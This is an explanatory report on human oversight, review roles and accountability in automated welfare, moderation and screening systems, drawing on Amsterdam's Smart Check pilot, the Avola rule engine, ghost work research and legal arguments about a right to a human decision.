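# Human presence and accountability in automated social computing systems

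## What human presence and accountability mean in an automated decision

A social computing system is software through which people deal with one another or with an institution, such as a social network or the program a city uses to process benefit claims. These systems now do much of the ranking, scoring and drafting that clerks, nurses and moderators once did alone, and the institutions that run them usually keep a person somewhere in the process. What that person can do is a separate question from who must answer for the result, though institutions often treat the person's role as if it settled who is accountable.

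For a few months in 2023, Amsterdam's welfare office used a program named Smart Check to score applications for benefits. The city described the rest of the procedure in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the public Dutch Algorithm Register. If the program labelled an application worthy of investigation, an employee of the enforcement department checked whether it was. If so, a second employee investigated and wrote an opinion, and a third, in another department, granted or refused the benefit. The city concluded that the procedure involved "meaningful human intervention" and no automated decision-making. It also gave staff training and written instructions to counter automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

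The label could lead an investigator to demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments could be late in the meantime. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of its investigations of applications, according to figures from a city adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

This case illustrates most of the report's terms. The applicant is the affected person, meaning the person the decision is about. The enforcement employee who checks the label is a reviewer, someone who checks, approves or changes a system's output in a particular case. An override is a decision that departs from the system's output, such as a reviewer's decision that a flagged application needs no investigation. An applicant contests a refusal by challenging it and getting someone with the power to change it to look again.

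The decision chain is every step that leads to an outcome for a person, from setting the rules and labelling data to hearing an appeal. In Amsterdam's Smart Check, most of that chain came before the reviewer. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and found that it computed a risk score from 15 features and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. The city had trained it on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "worthy of investigation", whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 percent of real cases. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was therefore too low. The published procedure let a reviewer clear individual files but gave them no way to change the threshold.

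### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers usually describe a person's role in an automated decision as in, on or out of the loop. For programming tools, *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) defines a person in the loop as one who approves every consequential action before it runs, and a person on the loop as one who monitors and steps in only for exceptions. When the person is out of the loop, the software acts alone, with occasional guidance.

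*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the loop metaphor with a causal test based on whether the system would still produce a decision if the person were removed. If it would not, the person is a gate and is therefore "in the loop". If it would, but the person could have stopped or altered the decision, the person is a switch and is therefore "on the loop". For example, someone who must press a button before a letter goes out is a gate, while someone who has an hour to recall the letter is a switch.

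In Smart Check, the human role differed by step. The system scored applications without human involvement, so people were out of the loop at that step. An enforcement employee had to check each flagged application before an investigation could begin, and so acted as a gate. Unflagged applications went ahead without an investigation by default, but the employee handling one could still refer it for investigation, and so acted as a switch. A person made every final decision. Calling the whole arrangement "human in the loop" describes only one or two of these roles.

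Passing the test is also very weak evidence of influence. Baum and Laux explicitly count a mandatory sign-off as in the loop, however routine it has become, so an employee who approves every file unread is causally necessary but contributes nothing. This is nominal review, in which a person signs off but has no real chance to change the outcome or, as in this case, never takes it. Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for the work of a person whom the institution has prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce its risks. On their account, a well-prepared supervisor on the loop may protect applicants better than a perfunctory clerk in it. Timing matters too, because a supervisor who reads the logs every Friday can change next week's decisions, but this doesn't help people who already have their letters.

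The mismatch can also run the other way, when the human has nearly all the influence and the software has little. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) cites a tool that generated medical histories for clinicians, who rarely saw them because nurses were too overworked to print and deliver the reports. A flowchart of the clinic's process would not show whether doctors read the reports.

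In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would drop the loop metaphor for deployed decision systems. They trace it to remotely operated machinery, where sensors send information to an operator and the operator sends instructions back. A decision about a person has no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping them informed, so the phrase can easily suggest that someone who is merely informed also has control. Dropping the metaphor is probably too much, since it is useful to ask whether the human acts as a gate or a switch, and people already use "in" and "on" the loop for that distinction. But optimistic uses of the phrase overstate what it establishes. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), for instance, claims that in-the-loop design "ensures continuous, active human participation" in critical decisions. Such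 design makes participation possible, but measurement is needed to establish whether anyone participates.

### Presence, control, responsibility and accountability

People often confuse four ideas behind terms like "human in the loop": presence, control, responsibility and accountability. A person is present if they take any part in the decision chain. They have control if they can actually change what happens, which takes information, time and authority as well as a way to intervene. Responsibility is a duty to do a task properly, and accountability means that somebody else can demand an explanation and act on it.

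Of these terms, responsibility and accountability are the easiest to confuse, and some languages have one word for both. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) ties responsibility to obligations defined in advance, and accountability to justifying one's conduct before an authority. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) describes a similar distinction in the charts offices use to divide up work, where several people can be "responsible" for carrying out a task but only one is "accountable", meaning that this person answers for it.

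Each of the four can occur without the next. Content moderators, for example, are present without much control. Clyde (2021) points out in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that a platform's software selects the suspect posts and determines which are removed immediately and which go to a person, and that this person, under pressure to go faster, ticks boxes that match the removal policies.

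Control without responsibility is common among people far from the case. Reinmund and colleagues describe how managerial priorities, such as long-term cost savings, can fix early on what a model will predict. Whoever sets that target steers every later case, while the duty towards this patient or this child stays with the frontline worker. (One may well think that the managers *ought* to carry some of that duty. It is easier to argue for that if "control" and "responsibility" are separate words.)

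Even a process run entirely by people can go unexamined for years, so that they have responsibility without accountability. Amsterdam's caseworkers are an example. They had always been responsible for flagging suspicious welfare applications. When the city measured their record as a benchmark for the software, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant quoted in the Pulitzer Center story, observed that nobody had tried to correct this systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times.

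A senior official may have to answer for a model that other people built, and a junior reviewer may take the blame for a system they had little control over. Madeleine Elish calls the reviewer's position a moral crumple zone. Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be held responsible for certain harms, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

### What it takes to be accountable

Most writers on algorithms borrow a definition of accountability that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, developed for the institutions of the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). It describes a relationship between an actor, who may be an individual or an organisation, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the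 actor may face consequences.

Bovens considers possible consequences essential to accountability, because without them the actor is only volunteering information. These need not be fines. They can include a ruined reputation, or action by a parliament on the recommendation of an ombudsman who has no power to impose sanctions. Kacianka and Pretschner report that the political scientist Staffan Lindberg's definition is narrower and includes only sanctions for *failing to give an account*. A welfare office that fully and promptly explained a terrible decision could therefore still face consequences for it under Bovens's definition, but not under Lindberg's.

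Transparency and participation resemble accountability but do not meet the definition. Publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to examine it, and giving advice before a decision is different from judging it afterwards with the power to impose consequences. Amsterdam provided transparency through its register entry and participation through its Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other outsiders. The council's objections led the city to remove variables such as age from the model. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, but the city went ahead and faced no consequences for doing so.

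Smart Check did have a real forum in the elected city council, although members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. The software flagged more people than caseworkers had, was no more accurate, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch applicants. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the council that the pilot was over. At a later meeting he said he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot with that much bias, and that parties would have rightly criticised him. Bovens observes that officials often adjust policy because they expect a forum to judge it, and this looks like a clear example.

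Software can meet only a small part of this scheme. Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", which lets people trace how each feature moved the score, so it could supply part of an explanation. It could not justify the city's choice to equalise the share of each group that it wrongly flagged rather than, say, the share of flags that were wrong. Only the people who made that choice could defend it. Software is even less able to face consequences, because a model that a city retrains or switches off loses no budget, career or reputation.

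In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) has the forum put its questions about the AI to a responsible party, meaning the people who develop or operate it. Kun's complaint that we cannot question today's AI is somewhat dated, because chat systems now answer questions, but a fluent reply from a program with nothing at stake is only what Bovens would call providing information. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) belongs to a more ambitious research programme. It examines what a software agent would need to participate in accountability relationships, and stresses that their broader purpose is learning and better conduct, with blame as only one part. If learning were the whole purpose, an agent that reliably changed its behaviour after criticism would go some way towards being accountable, though it still could not compensate an applicant or resign.

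Organisations can fill every part of an accountability relationship or leave any of them empty. The actor is missing when so many people handle a decision that no one is responsible for it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The forum can be missing for one group of people but not for another. For example, an Amsterdam applicant whom the city investigated needlessly and then paid late appears to have won, with no refusal to contest.

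A forum can ask a precise question of an actor with a duty to reply and still get little explanation. In October 2026 a British member of parliament asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's reply that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply listed other measures, including more reviews of Universal Credit claims, but gave no referral figures. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial in which a model picks claims for those reviews and, the department says, staff make all the decisions. Both statements can be true, since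 a review is not yet a fraud investigation, but the MP learned almost nothing from the reply about the department's use of models.

### Why the standard answer is to add a person

Institutions now say almost by reflex that "staff will make all decisions". Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute give the usual history in *Humans in the Loop* (2025). In the 1960s and 1970s, the designers of early expert systems such as MYCIN saw human intervention as inefficient or inconsistent and tried to minimise it. High-profile failures changed minds. COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for American courts, was found to produce racially biased results, and IBM's Watson Health gave "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatment recommendations. By the mid-2010s researchers increasingly favoured combining machine efficiency with human judgement, and regulators later wrote oversight into their rules.

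COMPAS gave scores to judges, and Watson made recommendations to doctors, so a person was already involved in both cases. This somewhat weakens the case for human presence as a remedy.

Adding a human reviewer is still attractive because it leaves the software unchanged. It also looks safer than full automation, which courts can strike down. South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting of applicants for a relief grant unconstitutional, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), and the government has appealed. Clyde suggests a deeper motive, that people want decisions someone can justify to them in conversation. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, though many expect to move that person *onto* the loop as confidence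 grows.

The policy scholar Ben Green, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, objected that it is "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He warned that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed systems and shirk accountability for the harm. Amsterdam's pilot is a fair test of this concern because the city took more care than most. A flagged applicant had to go through three employees before being refused. Their findings showed that the flags were often wrong, but the pilot ended because of a comparison of error rates across groups and an official who had to answer to a council. People who design or judge such systems therefore need to know when a person's presence changes the outcome or gives someone an answer.

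## Finding where people act in the system

You can learn what people do in a decision chain by following one real case all the way through. The chain starts before the case exists, when somebody chooses what the software will predict and what score will trigger an action. The later steps are labelling past data, entering the case, scoring it, signing off and, if the affected person objects, hearing an appeal. The questions to answer at each step are who acts, what that person sees, what they can change and how long they have.

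The answers need to be concrete. The first should give a job title and an employer, because "the benefits department" is too vague. The answer about what people see should cover only what is in front of them when they decide, which is often much less than the file contains. Establishing what they can change means listing every option open to them and what happens to the affected person after each one. The answer about time needs two figures: the minutes available per case (working hours divided by caseload) and the deadline after which the case moves on regardless.

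The April 2019 fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral shows why a vague account of where people act in a system is not enough. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the detection system sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without the exact location. The employee on duty, who was three days into the job and unsupervised, had to phone a guard, who then had to climb for six minutes to check. The guard went up to the wrong attic, and more than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. A flowchart of this procedure could accurately show a person verifying the alarm without showing any of these problems.

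The early steps are easy to leave out because the people who act there never handle the case. Whoever set the threshold of Amsterdam's Smart Check affected every applicant without meeting any of them. The caseworkers who closed the old investigations helped train the model, presumably without knowing it. Applicants also act at case entry, where a wrong date or a forgotten change of address carries through every later step. It also helps to follow a second case that the software let through, because different people may handle it, or nobody at all.

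### What a person can change

Chiodo and colleagues offer a precise way to answer the third question, using a model from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. The model is an oracle machine, a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source (the "oracle") and continue with the answer. In their version the oracle is a person, and they don't assume that this person is correct or even consistent.

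The classification depends on how many real queries there are. A question put to a person is a real query if different answers leave different sets of outcomes possible. It isn't real if every answer leads to the same result or the program discards the answer. Stopping the process doesn't count as an outcome.

Suppose a city office uses a program to handle housing benefit claims. In the first version, the program calculates the award and drafts the letter, and a clerk can only send the letter or stop it. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring, because the clerk answers no real query. The program computes a total function *h*, meaning one that has a result for every input. For a claim *x*, the letter is *h(x)*, whichever clerk is on duty.

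In the second version, the program summarises the claim and the clerk decides whether to pay, refuse or send a visiting officer. This is an endpoint action, meaning there is exactly one real query and it comes at the end. It corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the program turns the claim *x* into a single question, *h(x)*, and the person's answer, *f(h(x))*, is the output, with no further computation.

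In the third version, the program pauses partway for the clerk to say whether two people at the address live as a couple. If they do, the partner's income counts and the next question is about the partner's payslips; otherwise, it is about how they split the rent. An odd payslip may lead to another question, so nobody can say beforehand how many there will be. This is an involved interaction, which corresponds to a Turing reduction: the program can consult the person any number of times, and each question can depend on the earlier answers.

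A long questionnaire does not count as the third type. Twenty fixed yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice from 2^20 options, a little over a million. Chiodo and colleagues place such a questionnaire slightly above an endpoint action and below a full involved interaction. They concede that the equivalence means little to the person answering, who can answer twenty questions but can't read a million options.

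Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, even though it makes responsibility harder to assign. A person whom the program frequently consults has more chances to catch a mistake, and each question reveals something about what the program is doing at that point. They argue this from the structure of the computation and offer no experiment. They also expect each type of human involvement to fail in its own way. People who can only stop a process may get tired, trust it too much or lack the courage to halt it. An endpoint action makes everything depend on one screen and one judgement. In involved interaction, long exchanges can wear people down, and their many small answers may still barely change the result.

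The scheme needs some care in a benefits office. A driver who ignores a suggested route loses very little, but a claimant whose letter the clerk halts may have no money until somebody takes further action. If a colleague then works out the halted claim by hand, halting leads to a different outcome and is a real choice for the office as a whole. The type therefore depends on where the mapper draws the system's boundary. The scheme also does not always agree with Baum and Laux's test from the previous section. Under their test, a clerk who must click before the letter goes out is a gate and so "in the loop", but if the clerk's only alternative is to halt, Chiodo and colleagues would call the role trivial monitoring and put it *on* the loop.

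The classification also leaves out human input during training and development, such as a manager setting the threshold or people labelling the data, so it works best as one column of the map.

Verifying the type is harder than naming it, because it's easy to show that a person is present but takes a close look at the program to show that their answers matter. Chiodo and colleagues describe setups where human involvement is only superficial. A program might ask for something it could work out itself (their example is "What is 1+1?"), or collect a real human judgement and then ignore or invert it. A practical check is to run the same case twice with different answers. If the outcomes differ, the answer mattered in that case, though it may not in others.

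### What an official description leaves out

Outsiders usually have to start from what an institution publishes. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined how much they can learn this way by studying Avola, a tool that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch municipality use when assessing eligibility for welfare. Avola is a rule engine that applies the written law step by step, using rules validated by legal experts. Unlike Smart Check, it was not trained on past cases.

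The municipality's algorithm register listed the datasets Avola uses, the legal articles it applies, and the routes for complaints and freedom of information requests. It stressed that Avola makes no automatic decisions and that caseworkers have the final say. It also stated that staff had assessed the effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but gave only a "Yes" for each assessment.

The researchers drew a map from this entry and a few other public documents. They printed it on large sheets and gave it, with a worksheet, to two municipal employees, two ombudsman staff and two people from civil society organisations. Some of the questions would suit any mapping exercise: where would you place yourself on the map, what is missing, and which part would you like in more detail?

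Each group noticed different gaps. The municipal employees added the aldermen, the city politicians who had commissioned both Avola and the register and decide whether such systems go ahead. The civil society staff added ways to complain outside the municipality, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also wanted to know who had carried out the risk assessments, when, and for which version of the software. One of them pointed out that the entry couldn't show the conditions caseworkers work under when they decide. A caseworker may be short of time, and disagreeing with Avola may mean writing a justification for quality assurance staff to check. If so, the "final say" is formally an endpoint action but could easily become trivial monitoring.

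The ombudsman staff added the least and were the most sceptical of the exercise. One observed that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. They asked whether citizens would know what data about them the municipality was using.

De Troya and colleagues then used the maps in a safety analysis, a method from fields such as aviation. The analyst names a loss to prevent, draws who controls what and what feedback they receive, and works out how that control could fail. In their first scenario, based on a problem an ombudsman employee had raised, a check against government databases fails because the data are out of date. The caseworker trusts Avola because it "implements the law", misses the error, and wrongly denies the benefit, which can happen even when the rules match the statute.

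In the next scenario, the applicant's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The researchers obtained the unpublished rights assessment and found that the municipality kept no error figures for Avola. When asked, staff had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. If staff treat each complaint separately, a recurring fault may go unnoticed, so nobody asks the developer to fix it.

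These scenarios are hypothetical, and the study doesn't show that Avola wrongly denied anyone. It also involved only eight people across all its stages. None was a frontline caseworker, an applicant or one of Avola's developers, who would be the people to ask next. But the study is good evidence that a careful reader of the register could not have drawn the chain.

### Work that nobody lists

Official descriptions omit some human work because the institution doesn't recognise it as part of the system. *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) argues that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People infer it from indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and which indicators count depends on the setting. The podcast Talking About Organizations summarises the paper's cases as ones where only the product is visible, only the worker is visible, or neither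 is. Data labelling is an example of the first, since the dataset keeps the label but not the labeller's name. A caseworker spending an afternoon calming a family is an example of the second, because everyone knows the caseworker is there but no field in the database records what the afternoon achieved.

Written notes can show some of what people do between a system's official steps. *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (Saxena, 2023) used text analysis on the case notes of a child-welfare team that tried to reunite children with their birth parents. The analysis revealed caseworkers' labour that was not otherwise recorded, along with policy barriers and power imbalances that risk scores left out. Saxena warned against feeding such notes into predictive software because the notes have their own biases, but they are still useful for mapping where people act.

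Other workers are hidden on purpose. In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) use the term for the concealed human labour behind apps, websites and AI systems. Gray told Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* that such work arguably becomes ghost work when the service is presented as having no humans in the loop.

Gray and Suri describe an imagined freelancer in Hyderabad, Ayesha, based on time they had spent with such workers. An Uber driver shaves off his beard, and the software flags his account because his morning selfie no longer matches the photo on file. Ayesha compares the two thumbnail photos against a timer, and she isn't paid if it runs out. She clicks "okay" and the driver can pick up his passenger. Neither the driver nor the passenger knows she exists. Gray and Suri put the number of such checks at roughly 13,000 a day in the United States at the time. Ayesha performs what Chiodo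 and colleagues call an endpoint action, which many official reviewers cannot do.

The person on record may not be the one who makes the decision. Kala, a worker in Bangalore who classified text for a Microsoft platform, asked her teenage sons to judge whether a phrase containing "chick flick" was adult content. She said they were "more qualified to recognize these words than me".

More recent accounts describe the same kind of work on a much larger scale. Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn report in *Inside content moderation* that social platforms send unclear or sensitive posts to people. Companies outsource much of this reviewing to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, while the rules and algorithms come largely from Europe and North America. Moderators can therefore remove posts but can't change the rules they apply. In an opinion piece, *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety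 Profession*, Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026) argue that moderators and labellers have to carry out decisions they think are wrong in order to keep their jobs.

These workers also have little time for each case. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, report that workers in Africa and in South and Southeast Asia commonly review 1,000 cases in a shift, working up to 20 hours a day. Even a 20-hour shift would leave only 72 seconds per case. One former moderator described reading up to 700 violent or sexually explicit texts a day. Many workers also don't know what they are contributing to. Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, which supplies data to large technology companies.

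Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) drew on interviews with 113 moderators and labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Workers described post-traumatic stress, substance dependence and non-disclosure agreements that kept them from speaking out. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta replied that it requires its contractors to provide round-the-clock support on site, and OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. Interviews gathered by a labour rights group can't show how common these harms are. The non-disclosure agreements also make the system harder to map, because they prevent the people who know a step best from describing it.

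This workforce now extends beyond low-wage countries and simple tasks. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) found laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees training AI models. Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, according to an estimate in The Nation (2025). Conditions can be poor in richer countries too. CWA's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on data workers in the United States, lists problems including time pressure, inadequate training and unclear measures of performance. What looks like a conversation with software can also depend on human labour, as Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) found in the case of Kenyan workers and sex chatbots.

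### A completed map

The table maps the second version of the invented housing benefit system, in which the caseworker makes one choice at the end. All figures in the table are made up.

| Step | Who acts | What they see | What they can change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and threshold | Benefits manager, vendor's analyst | Error rates on last year's claims | Which claims the program marks as doubtful | Six weeks, once a year |
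| Labelling | Former caseworkers, through their old decisions | One claim at a time | The examples the program learns from | About 20 minutes a claim |
| Case entry | Claimant, counter clerk | The form and supporting papers | The facts used at every later step | 30 minutes |
| Scoring | Contractor's freelancer, for scans the software can't read | One cropped image of a payslip | The income figure | 20 seconds |
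| Sign-off | Caseworker | Summary, score and three options | Pay, refuse or send a visiting officer | 6 minutes |
| Appeal | Senior officer new to the case | Full file and the claimant's letter | This decision, but not the threshold | Six weeks |

A freelancer with 20 seconds can change the claimant's income during scoring, a step the office would probably describe as automatic. The caseworker then sees that figure in the summary, presented as fact. The senior officer can correct one claimant's result but cannot change a bad threshold for the rest.

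Several signs suggest that a map like this is incomplete:

- An entry describes an action without a person. "Claims are prioritised" conceals whoever chose the order.
- A company's name stands where a job title should be. The company may have subcontracted the work.
- The times don't add up. A caseworker with six minutes per claim can't sign off 150 claims in a day, because that would take 15 hours.
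- Someone can stop the process, but the map doesn't show what happens to the claimant next.
- Complaints reach a caseworker, and no line runs from there to the people who set the rules. If the mapper asks and the line really doesn't exist, that is a fault in the institution.
- Each new group of people still adds something. The Avola map had gaps that only certain participants could see, so a map that only managers have checked is almost certainly unfinished.

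## Deciding which decisions need a person

The map of the housing benefit office shows a caseworker signing off every claim. Whether that is necessary depends on what the caseworker is there to do. Catching wrong income figures requires the payslips and the skill to read them, but a phone and half an hour to talk may matter more when the job is to explain a refusal to a frightened tenant.

### What the person is there to do

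Legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles for a human in the loop, and one person can hold several. Their paper, *Humans in the Loop*, is separate from the history of the same name by Wagner and colleagues. The table gives an example of each role from the invented housing benefit office.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit the output to the case, counteract bias | A caseworker sees that the software read a yearly bonus as monthly pay |
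| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | A supervisor halts all letters after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the outcome more acceptable | A caseworker writes out why the claim failed |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as more than a data record | Someone hears the tenant out before refusing |
| Accountability | Carry legal liability or moral responsibility | A named manager answers for refusals |
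| Stand-in | Serve as proof that the institution did something about the risks | The office's brochure mentions "staff review" |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Letters wait a day for a signature |
| Warm body | Preserve someone's job | The office keeps a post that has little left to do |
| Interface | Help people use and understand the system | A counter clerk explains the form and the result |

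These roles need different people and can conflict. A caseworker who clears 150 claims a day provides hardly any friction. A counter clerk may explain a refusal very well but have no power to change it, while the tenant reasonably assumes the clerk can. The person in the accountability role can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely control.

Some people defend keeping even a "warm body" in the post. The Social Science Research Council (2026) reports that unions see human-in-the-loop laws as a vital protection against job losses. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but the office shouldn't also count the post as a safeguard for tenants.

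Designers often assign each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine, without asking what purpose the person serves. They expect the combination to have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap, after "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". Combining people and machines creates new problems, such as clumsy handovers and skills that fade from disuse. For example, a self-driving car that returns control moments before a crash leaves its driver with too little time to prevent the crash and open to blame for it.

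The same thing could easily happen in the benefits office. The office might have software do the arithmetic and caseworkers judge hardship, because each is good at that task. The caseworker would then see a summary and a score, which contain almost no information about hardship. After a year, the caseworker may also have forgotten how to calculate an award, and so be unable to take over when the software fails. Crootof and colleagues recommend stating which role the person has and why, and then regulating the person and the software as one system, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

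### Why a decision might belong to a person

A reviewer who is there to correct errors is worth having only if results improve. There are also arguments that some decisions belong to people even if software would get just as many right. Two cases help to test these arguments. In one, an office refuses a tenant's claim for housing benefit. In the other, a screening programme reads a woman's mammogram and tells her whether it is clear or she needs more tests.

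Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines an idea that often lies unstated behind calls for human judgement, which he calls individual justice. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Justice requires assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them.
2. A trained model can only generalise from earlier cases. A fixed rule generalises too, because its author settled the matter before this case arose.
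3. A person can weigh a circumstance that neither the data nor the rule anticipated.
4. Only human judgement can therefore provide this kind of justice.

Binns accepts the conclusion. Geddes (2022) makes a related complaint about courts in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, arguing that predictions draw their authority from patterns in a population, whereas legal judgements have historically drawn theirs from careful attention to the individual.

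Suppose the tenant returned a form three weeks late because she was in hospital after a stroke, and the rule has no exception for this. She needs someone with the authority to set the deadline aside. But much of her file is arithmetic, and individual justice has no bearing on whether the office added up her rent correctly. It also has little bearing on the mammogram. Whether a shadow is a tumour is a question of fact, and radiologists learn to answer it by generalising from earlier scans. Individual justice matters again when a doctor and a frail woman of 85 discuss whether she should have surgery.

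The claim that only people can weigh unforeseen circumstances is weaker than it was in 2022. Smart Check's 15 features could not account for a stroke, but a current language model can read the tenant's letter and draft a case for an exception. People generalise too, and a caseworker who has heard forty hospital stories will judge the next one against them. The remaining argument for involving a person is that somebody must have the authority to decide that a rule should not apply in a particular case, and there are good reasons not to give software that power.

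In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson start with criminal trials. Their first premise is that, among equals, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement. Software can't meet this condition because, unlike a juror, it could never be a defendant. The two hold that being open to the same judgement matters apart from accuracy, so a machine's verdicts would lack something even if they were always correct.

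It is unclear how realistic the reversal must be. A well-paid official could legally claim housing benefit but will probably never need to. Requiring only the legal possibility does little for the tenant, but requiring a realistic prospect of needing help would rule out many human decision-makers. A defender could say that the legal possibility still counts, because officials would have to live under their own rules if their luck changed. The reversal argument applies to the tenant, since a public office is using its power over her, but less strongly than it applies to prison. It hardly applies to the mammogram, because nobody is passing judgement on the woman.

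A third argument is that someone must be able to answer for the decision. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a study of the European Union's AI Act, bases this argument on the purpose of legal liability, which is to compensate victims and deter bad conduct. Software can't pay compensation and doesn't fear consequences, so a person must be answerable for what it does.

The argument's last step doesn't follow. Companies and city governments are not human beings, yet they pay compensation and change their conduct to avoid paying more. The tenant needs someone who will explain the refusal and can reverse it. A woman whose tumour the programme missed needs a hospital that will investigate and compensate her. Neither needs a person to have approved the original output. Requiring that approval could make things worse if the hospital then blames a radiologist who had a few seconds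 per scan. The argument supports holding a person or organisation accountable, but it doesn't settle who should make the first decision.

Corrêa and colleagues also defend human oversight as a source of empathy. In their example, a teacher talks to a student who keeps failing and learns of an undiagnosed condition or of siblings who need care. The teacher can then offer a later deadline or another kind of assessment. This works because the teacher has time to talk and the power to adjust the requirements. The caseworker with six minutes and three options has very little of either. In screening, empathy matters most when someone tells the woman her result, and a good nurse can show it whether a person or a machine read the scan.

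### The case against a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that there is no good basis for a general right to have a person make a decision. People make mistakes and have prejudices, and the reasons they give may not be their real ones. Affected people can submit evidence and appeal even when software makes the first decision. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would require institutions to build accurate systems that respect equality, privacy and due process.

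The argument from accuracy is that requiring a human decision can cause more errors. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 600 of them have cancer. Software alone finds 540 of the cancers, while a radiologist who can override it finds 520, because they dismiss some faint shadows that the software flagged correctly. Requiring the radiologist therefore means 20 more missed cancers. Suppose also that a benefits office decides 50,000 claims a year, and that staff get 4 percent wrong where software gets 3 percent wrong. Keeping staff in charge produces 500 more wrong decisions a year. These figures are invented, and real ones could favour the people, but anyone who defends a human decision on principle has to say how many additional errors they would accept to keep it.

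There are several replies, and they work better for the tenant than for the mammogram:

- *Accuracy needs a true answer to compare with.* Screening programmes can eventually get one, because missed cancers tend to show up later. For benefits, the "truth" may be an earlier official's opinion, like the label "worthy of investigation" in Amsterdam.
- *Errors differ in kind.* The radiologist who misses 20 cancers may also spare hundreds of women a needless biopsy. An office that wrongly pays one tenant and wrongly refuses another has made two errors, but only one of them might leave somebody homeless.
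- *An average can hide who bears the errors.* A system can do better overall and worse for women, or for people with unusual jobs.
- *Software repeats its mistakes.* One bad rule affects every similar tenant, while twenty caseworkers make different mistakes. This point cuts both ways, since a uniform error is easier to find and fix. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only when it measured their record.

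An institution can also reserve human decisions for appeals. If software decides all 50,000 claims and 2 percent of claimants appeal, a senior officer has 1,000 files to examine properly. This keeps most of the software's accuracy and still lets claimants reach someone with authority. But people who are ill, frightened or unsure of the procedure may never appeal, and a tenant can lose their home while waiting for an appeal to be decided.

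Huq's case against a *general* right to a human decision succeeds. The case for involving a person is still strong when a public body uses its power against someone, the outcome depends on judgement, and a mistake would do serious harm before an appeal could fix it. A refusal of benefits often meets all three conditions. Mammograms should usually be read by whatever combination of people and software best finds cancers without too many false alarms.

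### Choosing where to put the person

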